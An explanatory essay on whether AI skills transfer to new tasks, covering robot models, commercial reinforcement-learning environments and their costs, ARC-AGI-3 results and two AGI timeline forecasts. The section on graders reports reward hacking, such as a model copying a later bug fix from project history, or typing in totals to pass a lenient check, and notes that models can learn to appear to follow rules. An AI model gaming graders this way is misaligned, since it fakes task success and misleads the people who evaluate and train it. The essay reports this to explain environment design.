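Most of Waymo's driving skill evidently transfers to new places. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that in some cities the company goes from mapping the streets to offering paid rides within months, and that a lack of rules for robotaxis can make this much slower elsewhere. But when Waymo announced that it would enter Germany, it still planned to map the streets and test with specialist drivers first, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). An American driver visiting Germany wouldn't need that preparation.

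### Robots that begin with pre-training

Robots have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models do. If each skill required its own long period of physical practice, household and factory robots would be a long way off. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he set out a series of difficult chores for humanoid robots in 2025, but that robots were doing many of the chores within months.

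Google DeepMind's newest robot model starts with broad training and then practises for a particular job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in November as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, while a second model tracked progress. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into a container in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time.

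Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved the model considerably, and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real production line. The Chinese journalist 宋 (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google did not disclose the length of the trial or the number of attempts. Even so, a few weeks is far less than Waymo's years on the road. The job is also much easier to learn, because the brackets don't behave unpredictably and a dropped one does little harm. If the 96% applied to each bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would make about 20 mistakes for a person to fix, which may be acceptable in a factory, whereas a car that mishandled one junction in 25 would be useless.

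The new model's gains also varied widely between tasks. It succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox but only 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, while an earlier model scored 0% on both, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Weeks of training may be enough for one skill but not for another that looks no harder to a person.

General language models can now control robots with even less practice. In October, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) described how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had promoted for computer work, used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. It took five iterations to get an impressive result.

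Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this kind of learning more systematically, on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and it was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The language models could rely largely on what they already knew, whereas DeepMind's AdA had needed centuries of practice in a similar world before it could learn new tasks this quickly.

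That knowledge was much less useful for some of the chores. Across 90 dishwasher episodes, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Pre-training may teach a model which keys make up a melody but not how wet cloth slides through its fingers, although the particular hands and simulator may also have limited the models' performance. The test was entirely in simulation, so it is weak evidence of how much more practice a real robot would need.

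Tests on real robots also show rapid progress. The robotics company XDOF gives models 16 tasks on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second on its index of robot skill, ahead of every model designed for robots. It also finds that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

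Language models may still depend on practice done by another system. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate program that turns a command such as "walk forward" into joint movements. Developers commonly train such controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a robot can fall millions of times without damage. The language model then only has to choose the commands, which it can often learn in a few attempts.

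## Training environments built for AI agents

A simulated robot can practise walking in existing physics software. Office work has no equivalent, so a developer that wants a model to practise bookkeeping or software repair has to build an environment for it or pay another company to build one. The leading developers now do this on a large scale. They train a single model in thousands of separate environments, each covering a small piece of work, rather than looking for one open-ended world like XLand. This resembles Schaul's collection of narrow language games, though people still choose most of the environments.

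Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model, and that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop an agent that can use them. They also report that by January 2026, more than 35 companies had started up to sell environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees.

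### Inside a copied spreadsheet program

*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), by Barber and Denain of the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and companies that sell environments, half of them interviewed in writing. One of its examples is a copy of Excel. The model gets a list of sales and has to make a pivot table (a summary that the program calculates from the raw data) showing revenue by region. The environment consists of the copied program, the tools for operating it, the starting data, the instruction and a grader (the industry's term for a verifier). A mistake in any of these parts can spoil the training.

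The copy may not behave like the original. A researcher at one AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that sellers often have a language model build a buggy website that is useless for training. If the copied spreadsheet crashes whenever a cell is blank, the model being trained may learn to fill blanks with zeros, which would distort averages in the real program.

The tools available in training determine which skills the model practises. A model that always has a command for creating a whole pivot table will not learn to navigate menus, which it may need to do in a program without such a command.

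The data supplied in training environments are often too tidy. If every sale in the files is labeled "North" or "South", the model never has to decide whether "Nth" and "north (old)" are the same region, although real office workers may spend much of their time on such decisions.

A task's wording can greatly change its difficulty. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, an environment where agents schedule meetings. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary language. People asking for a meeting rarely quote identifiers, so a developer who trained only on tasks that gave identifiers would have a model much less useful than its scores suggested.

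A grader can be too lenient or too strict. If it checks only the totals, the model can pass by typing in the right numbers instead of making a pivot table, and those numbers will be wrong as soon as someone adds a sale. If it requires an exact match with a reference file, it will fail a correct table that lists the regions in a different order.

Graders also break down. In a project to train a model to paint watercolours by writing code, an attempt scored zero if the picture took too long to render or the scoring program was unavailable. Training would have discouraged what the model had done, even if the painting was good. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the developer fixed this by leaving such attempts out of training.

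### Graders that a model can game

Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to repair a bug may search the project's history for the version in which a programmer later fixed it, and copy the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but it remained a top concern.

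A more elaborate grader does not always help. In an environment for drawing a pelican, one set of checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even when the model had not learned to draw the bird, so the feedback was not "aligned" in Schaul's terms. The developers added a second model to judge the picture, but its feedback was not "informative" in those terms, because the scores gave the first model too little to learn from.

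Some sellers grade how an agent reaches a result as well as the result itself. Plato, which builds simulated workplaces, checks how an agent reached its answer and whether it followed the rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. This makes cheating harder, but someone has to specify the rules, and a model can learn to appear to follow them. Even a solution reached without cheating may be poor. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task pass its tests, though some are much better designed than others.

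Difficulty matters too, because with DeepSeek's method a model learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time before they would use a task. At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is:

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

With 128 attempts it is about 92%. If every attempt fails, the developer cannot tell whether the task is very hard or impossible, unless a person who has not seen the answer solves it. One interviewee suggested keeping some of these tasks anyway, since the model may be able to learn them after practising on easier ones. The interviewee also suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. The developer therefore has to keep replacing tasks that become too easy as the model improves.

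Developers use environments for reinforcement learning, for testing models, and for training models to imitate successful attempts. Imitation needs just one good attempt per task, so it is practical where a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder said that developers trailing the leaders favour imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

### What environments cost

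According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of a website costs about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack. The tasks cost extra, usually between $200 and $2,000 each, though a few very complex software tasks cost $20,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

The cost of a copied program can be spread over hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, the $20,000 website adds $100 to the price of each, and the $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, fewer than the 700,000 games that software assembled for the first XLand agent.

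Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that developers should pay more for each task. They started from the cost of practising on it. They expected an attempt at a typical task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year, and they priced the tokens at $15 per million, the amount customers then paid for output from Grok 4, a model made by xAI. With 64 attempts, one training run costs:

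64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total cost is $2,400. Attempts in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would cost $480 over five runs, so costs were predicted to rise fivefold in a year.

Erdil and colleagues compare a developer who spends $2,400 on practice and $100 on the task itself to someone who puts cheap tyres on a Ferrari. If 30% of $100 tasks are useless, compared with 5% of carefully made $500 tasks, the expensive tasks are the better deal. Including practice, each useful task costs about $3,050 ($2,900 / 0.95) with the expensive tasks and about $3,570 ($2,500 / 0.7) with the cheap ones. If practice costs only $240 per task, the cheap tasks are the better deal, at about $490 per useful task compared with $780.

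The conclusion therefore depends on the cost of practice, and Erdil and colleagues had a commercial interest in a high figure because their company, Mechanize, sells environments. They also say that DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question to train R1, but R1-Zero's training used 16, which would reduce the $2,400 to $600. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that practising on a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000 in total. He reasoned that developers pay perhaps a third as much for computation as they charge their customers, and that they also train on many smaller tasks. He expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on reinforcement-learning compute, because a company can buy more computing power much faster than it can expand the production of good tasks.

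Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Some months later, Barber and Denain reported a range of $200 to $2,000, which was mostly lower. Still, $2,000 is a lot for a single task, and the argument for quality gets stronger as tasks get longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the price of output from Claude Fable 5.2 as $40 per million tokens. At that price, the original calculation comes to $6,400.

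### Do experts limit the supply?

Software engineers usually build the copied program, but Kourabi and Patel explain that accountants, doctors and lawyers often design the tasks, write model answers and decide what earns a reward. If every kind of work needs months of experts' time, the supply of environments may grow slowly.

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding the experts isn't very hard. Managing them and checking their work is harder. A researcher worried that contractors would have a language model do the job. Another founder's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks that were good enough.

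Programming needs less of this labour because much of the material already exists. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a system that starts from 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to 30,000 projects on GitHub. A language model reads each project's files and works out how to install it. The system then runs the project's tests with and without the programmer's change. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails without the change, all the failing tests pass with it, and no other test starts to fail. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the proposed changes.

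SWE-smith gets more tasks from each project by having a language model plant new bugs in working code. It keeps a bug if the bug makes at least one existing test fail. Both systems produce thousands of tasks without an expert writing each one, but they rely on code and tests that people wrote earlier for other reasons. Hospital discharges and divorce settlements have no comparable archive with automatic tests.

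Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI can replace the experts. SPADE's model improved by practising in environments it had written, though mostly on similar puzzles. Some companies were trying to have models write rubrics, the criteria for grading an answer, but in January people still wrote most of them. In October, Plato raised $16 million, partly to pay professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, and the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data for building practice environments.

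This spending suggests that buyers still thought human work was worth paying for, but it does not prove that AI cannot write such tasks. If practising on a task costs far more than creating it, even a small improvement in quality can be worth an accountant's fee. Language models can already do much of the programming for a copied website or a simulated office. They have more trouble judging whether a new task is worth learning and whether its grader rewards what a good accountant would do, because errors in these judgements are hard to detect without an accountant.

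### Games that come without instructions

However many environments a developer buys, they will cover only a small part of the work people do, so the approach also depends on skills transferring to other tasks. The people who make environments mostly agree on this. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should share common skills, and a founder said that mathematics problems are easy to make but improve other abilities less than some other kinds of practice do.

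ARC-AGI-3 directly tests whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar environment. François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to find out how to win, then use that knowledge on later levels, which combine the earlier ideas.

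The foundation set up its own game studio and found that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two completed every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

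The score depends on how quickly the player learns. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is:

(h/a)²

The credit for beating the human figure is also limited. If the person takes 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores 25%; if it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Random or repetitive play therefore earns almost nothing, even if it occasionally finishes a level.

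When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 did no better, with 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose extremely fast:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
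| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz, but Faisal gives 81.2%. With either figure, Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one.

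The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it chooses notes to carry forward between moves. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software compresses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that on one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

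ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same interface, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that interface. The adapted setup is arguably a fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move, and it is closer to how customers would use these models on long tasks. The 100% therefore shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with suitable software around it, but comparing it with a March score from the standard setup would exaggerate how much the models themselves improved.

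### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores show

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the games' levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording each object's position, each control's effect and its planned sequence of moves. Unlike AdA, which could handle only games from the simulated world it had trained in, GPT-6 Astra played these games as a general language model.

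But it cost much more than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

In March, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that models could automate a subject only if they had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check the results, and that they were still tied to training on specific kinds of tasks. The foundation's own games are meant to need no special knowledge, and within six months a model had nearly solved them. This is good evidence against the view that practice in built environments produces only narrow skills.

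It would be stronger evidence if the developers had disclosed their training. The test games are secret, so a model cannot have memorised them. But a developer could have a model write a great many similar games, practise on them and learn a general method for this type of puzzle. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. For example, when Gemini 3 saw a grid of numbers from one of those tests, it referred to the correct colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. To make this kind of preparation harder, the secret ARC-AGI-3 games use many mechanics that the public games lack. If developers did train on similar games, the result would show that AI-written environments can cover one kind of task very thoroughly, but it would be weaker evidence of transfer to other kinds.

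Work outside the largest companies suggests that a good method accounts for part of the improvement. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available Chinese language model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics processor. The system tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and records what it has confirmed or ruled out. It does not train on the test games. But people designed this procedure for ARC's tests, so the system is less general than a model that comes up with such a procedure by itself. Help of this sort can also work on one game and fail on another. In the foundation's early trials, one team's software raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

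According to Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it never explicitly trained on. Controlling a robot is very different from answering questions or writing code, so this looks like broader transfer than SPADE achieved, though the improvement could also come from better pre-training.

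The ARC-AGI-3 games leave out most of what makes work difficult. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, there is a definite way to win, and no one gives vague instructions or changes their mind. Most games take a person only a few minutes. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says that GPT-6 Astra's score does not make it AGI. ARC Prize is now working on a test of whether AI can come up with new ideas, which it hopes to release in early 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, expected in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model would have many problems with open-ended work and do best where a computer can check the answer.

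Epoch AI's tests on its own work support that expectation so far. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. Epoch later tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

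Plentiful practice may not be enough to make a model good at a job, even where the answers are easy to check. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but described it as bad at software engineering, although developers have more environments for code than for almost anything else. Passing a project's tests is only part of a software engineer's job, and it is the part that is easiest to grade in those environments.

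## Two forecasts that turned a training requirement into a date

Current models still fall short of AGI, and nobody knows how much more training would close the gap. Two well-known forecasts made numerical estimates anyway. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, to help work out when someone could afford it. Three years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated fast training as one of ten hurdles and concluded that AGI was very unlikely before 2043. The first forecast now looks about twenty years too late. The second covers another 16 years, but some of its premises already look wrong.

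### Model size, examples and the length of a task

By "transformative AI" (TAI), Cotra means a system that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast, either by taking over a wide range of jobs or by automating science and engineering. A system could do nearly all intellectual work and still take years to have that effect, so the bar is higher than for AGI. Her formula for the training requirement is:

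training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs in each second of experience. The model has to learn from K × P^0.8 examples, where P is its number of parameters and K is a constant, about 1,700. H, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model did well on one example. H might be about a second for predicting the next word and a year for running a shop.

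One of Cotra's own examples is a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that it would need at least 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations a second, which makes it somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain. The formula then requires about 65 billion examples. If each one takes an hour of play, the total is:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations

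At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that would cost about $230 million. (Her printed calculation uses 100 billion parameters, but only 3 billion gives her total.) The same model would cost about $650,000 if ten seconds of play were enough to judge an example, and $2 trillion if it took a year.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and that natural selection had improved this ability over generations lasting months or years. If it takes a year of life to find out which of two animals learns better, each training example might have to last a year too. She imagined agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several years of their own time, which would be self-play on a much larger scale than XLand.

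With Cotra's central guess of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives about 650 trillion such examples, which only a simulator running far faster than real time could supply. Her estimate of the computation required assumes that suitable data and environments are available, so a sceptic who thinks the environments are the hard part could accept all her numbers and still expect AGI to arrive later.

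She also gave several reasons why shorter examples might be enough. Adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before anyone can see the effect, and people could similarly reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results. A model might also learn short pieces of reasoning and then combine them, or learn methods on five-minute tasks that also work on day-long ones.

The average length of an example depends heavily on the mixture of short and long ones. Suppose that 80% of the examples last one second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, 80% of what remains last a hundred seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average example then lasts about 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead of 80%, the average is more than four years.

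### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra compared these estimates with the computation biology had used. A human brain might perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. She multiplied this by roughly a thousand because AI systems learned much less efficiently than people. GPT-3 had trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar had trained on several hundred human lifetimes of play.

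She gave this "lifetime anchor" a probability of only 5%, because if it were right, companies could probably have afforded to train a transformative system already, and none had. Steven Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) that nobody can use a learning algorithm before discovering it. If researchers worked out how the brain learns, he argued, the thousandfold penalty would no longer make sense, because they could program the method directly instead of imitating each neuron, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and progress since 2021 has come from neural networks of the kind Byrnes set aside.

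At the other extreme, the "evolution anchor" adds up the computation done by every nervous system since neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at once, most of them about as simple as a nematode worm, and that each performed 10,000 operations a second. That comes to 10⁴¹ operations over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (operations) | Probability |
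|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. All these figures are for the methods of 2020.

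Her formula counts the computation needed to run the model but not its environment. For text this hardly matters, since showing a model the next page takes almost no computation. But an attempt to repeat evolution would also have to simulate food, water, weather and terrain. She thought the model would probably still account for most of the computation, though she was less sure for rich simulated worlds.

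Whether that is right depends on how detailed the animals' simulated surroundings need to be. Increasing the evolution anchor by 40% would provide about 8 billion operations a second for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which might be enough for a detailed video game. But shared among 10²¹ worms, that is only 4,000 operations a second each. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10¹¹ operations a second, the total would rise ten-million-fold, to 10⁴⁸. The worms may not need that much detail, and a designer could leave most of them out. Still, people who treat the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computation AGI could require should allow for a much higher one. Better learning algorithms wouldn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate the physics.

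### How the requirement became a date

At 2020 prices, 3 × 10³⁴ operations would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. Three trends could make this affordable. Chips get cheaper, companies spend more on training, and better algorithms reduce the computation required for a given result. Forecasters combine all three in a measure called effective compute. If it grows at a steady rate, the waiting time is:

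years = log(required ÷ available) / log(yearly growth)

GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, so the gap was a factor of 3 × 10¹¹. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's assumptions amounted to growth of about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the gap would close in 21 years, in 2041. Her full calculation gave a median around 2050 because it included anchors that required more compute and assumed that budget growth would eventually slow.

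Effective compute actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. At that rate, the same gap would close after 11 years, in 2031. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model with a median forecast of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into it in 2025, the result was AGI in 2030.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to do equally well. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could not optimise directly for a system that nobody had built. But algorithms for leading models improved about threefold a year, instead of the 1.3-fold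 she expected. Alexander's explanation is that image classification was an easy task with few improvements left to find, whereas leading models still had a lot of room to improve.

By contrast, her choice of anchors mattered much less than her critics had feared. The highest and lowest anchors largely cancelled out, and a model that uses only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. A training requirement a thousand times larger adds more than five years to the wait at 3.6-fold annual growth, but less than three at 10.7-fold. So AGI could need far more training than its developers expect, as sceptics argue, and still arrive soon, as long as more computation can provide the extra training and growth stays this fast.

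Alexander judges that the shortest horizon is now ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not become AGI. This confuses how long a task takes a person with how long an example has to last for a model to learn from it. Language models learn mostly by predicting one token at a time, then practice on tasks much shorter than a year, yet they now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If anything, this supports Cotra's suggestion that skills learned on short examples can carry over to longer tasks, though it doesn't show that they will carry over to projects lasting a year.

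### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and short-horizon training looked more promising. She had also lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. She still saw reasons for delay, including regulation and the huge investments required.

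By 2026 she was working at METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would automate nearly all AI research and development by the end of the year, according to a summary of a post from her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In March she wrote in another post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her January predictions about software engineering felt "much too conservative" after less than two months.

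The original model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. One reason, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022, is that Cotra gave a range of values for the training requirement but single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, which made the model overconfident. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still uses her approach. It estimates the effective compute required to automate programming and then works out when developers will reach it, but it bases the requirement on METR's measurements instead of on biology.

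### Ten hurdles before 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can learn to perform nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including training and robot bodies, and required such systems to be in use on a large scale.

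This definition excludes many systems that most people would call AGI. A system as intelligent as a person that wrote well-cited scientific papers and advised governments would not count if it were too expensive or couldn't stock shelves. The forecast is therefore compatible with astonishing progress, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected quite a lot of it. They also thought AGI was likely to meet their strict definition by 2100.

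They gave a probability to each of ten requirements, assuming in each case that the earlier ones had come true:

| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
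| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Even if AI were certain to meet the training requirement, learning faster than humans, the product would rise to only 1.0%. If the requirements for algorithms and running costs were also certain to be met, it would rise to about 10%, so the other seven requirements alone would keep the forecast at the bottom of the judges' range. One of those seven is robots, which someone who cares only about intellectual work can drop, raising the 10% to 17%.

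### Does AI have to spend twenty years at school?

The 40% rests on the soufflé argument, that some skills can only be learned by making one attempt after another. People take 20 to 30 years to become chemists or lawyers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that if AGI had to learn the same way, and its algorithms and hardware arrived just before 2043, it would not be ready to do those jobs until about 2073. Passive learning might not be a substitute. They compared it to raising a child strapped to a chair, with only films, sounds and tastes, and expecting the child to stand up and go to college.

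They saw ways round the problem but doubted that any would work soon enough for the huge variety of jobs. Developers could simulate the tasks, use cameras and sensors to record enormous numbers of people at work, or have many agents practise at once and pool what they learn. They can also copy a trained system, so copies of an AI with a chemistry degree could each specialise in a different branch of the subject at the same time.

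When they posted the essay on an online forum, a critic objected that human-like learning would be fast enough. A child can learn most physical skills in ten years, and an adult can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours. The critic argued that ten thousand copies of an AI sharing their experience should cut the learning time at least tenfold. For research done on computers, the AI could also run faster and fit 20 years of human experience into two.

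The forecasters agreed with most of this. They said training time would not be an obstacle if AGI-capable algorithms already existed in 2023, but would become one if the algorithms arrived in, say, 2038, only a few years before the deadline. They also expected real-world practice to slow progress, as it had for self-driving cars, but said they were open to a figure higher than 40%. One of them suggested that AI might first become excellent at AI research through massive parallel practice, then use what it had learned to master everything else.

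That reply weakens the case for treating training as a separate hurdle. The 40% depends heavily on when the algorithms arrive, so someone who expects them in 2030 should give a much higher figure than someone who expects them in 2040.

### The trouble with multiplying ten probabilities

If ten requirements each have a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 35%. At 80% each, it is 11%, and at 70% it is less than 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". They still thought it was fair, because they had kept the requirements general and had adjusted each probability on the assumption that the earlier requirements had been met. For example, they assumed that a world with AGI in sight would build chip factories much faster than today's world does.

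But the method can go wrong when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a student needs an above-average total across five exams to pass a course. If the results are independent, the chance of passing is about 50%. Multiplying five probabilities of 50% would instead give the chance of beating the average in every exam, which is only 1 in 32.

AI has similar trade-offs. An algorithm that needs little computation makes a system cheaper to run and reduces the number of chips factories must make. The forecasters estimated that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Much of the probability that running costs fall below $25 an hour comes from cases where AGI needs little computation, and in those cases the chance of making enough chips should be well above 46%. Correct conditional probabilities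 would account for this, but they are hard to estimate in one's head, and small errors in the same direction multiply.

### The 2023 premises in late 2026

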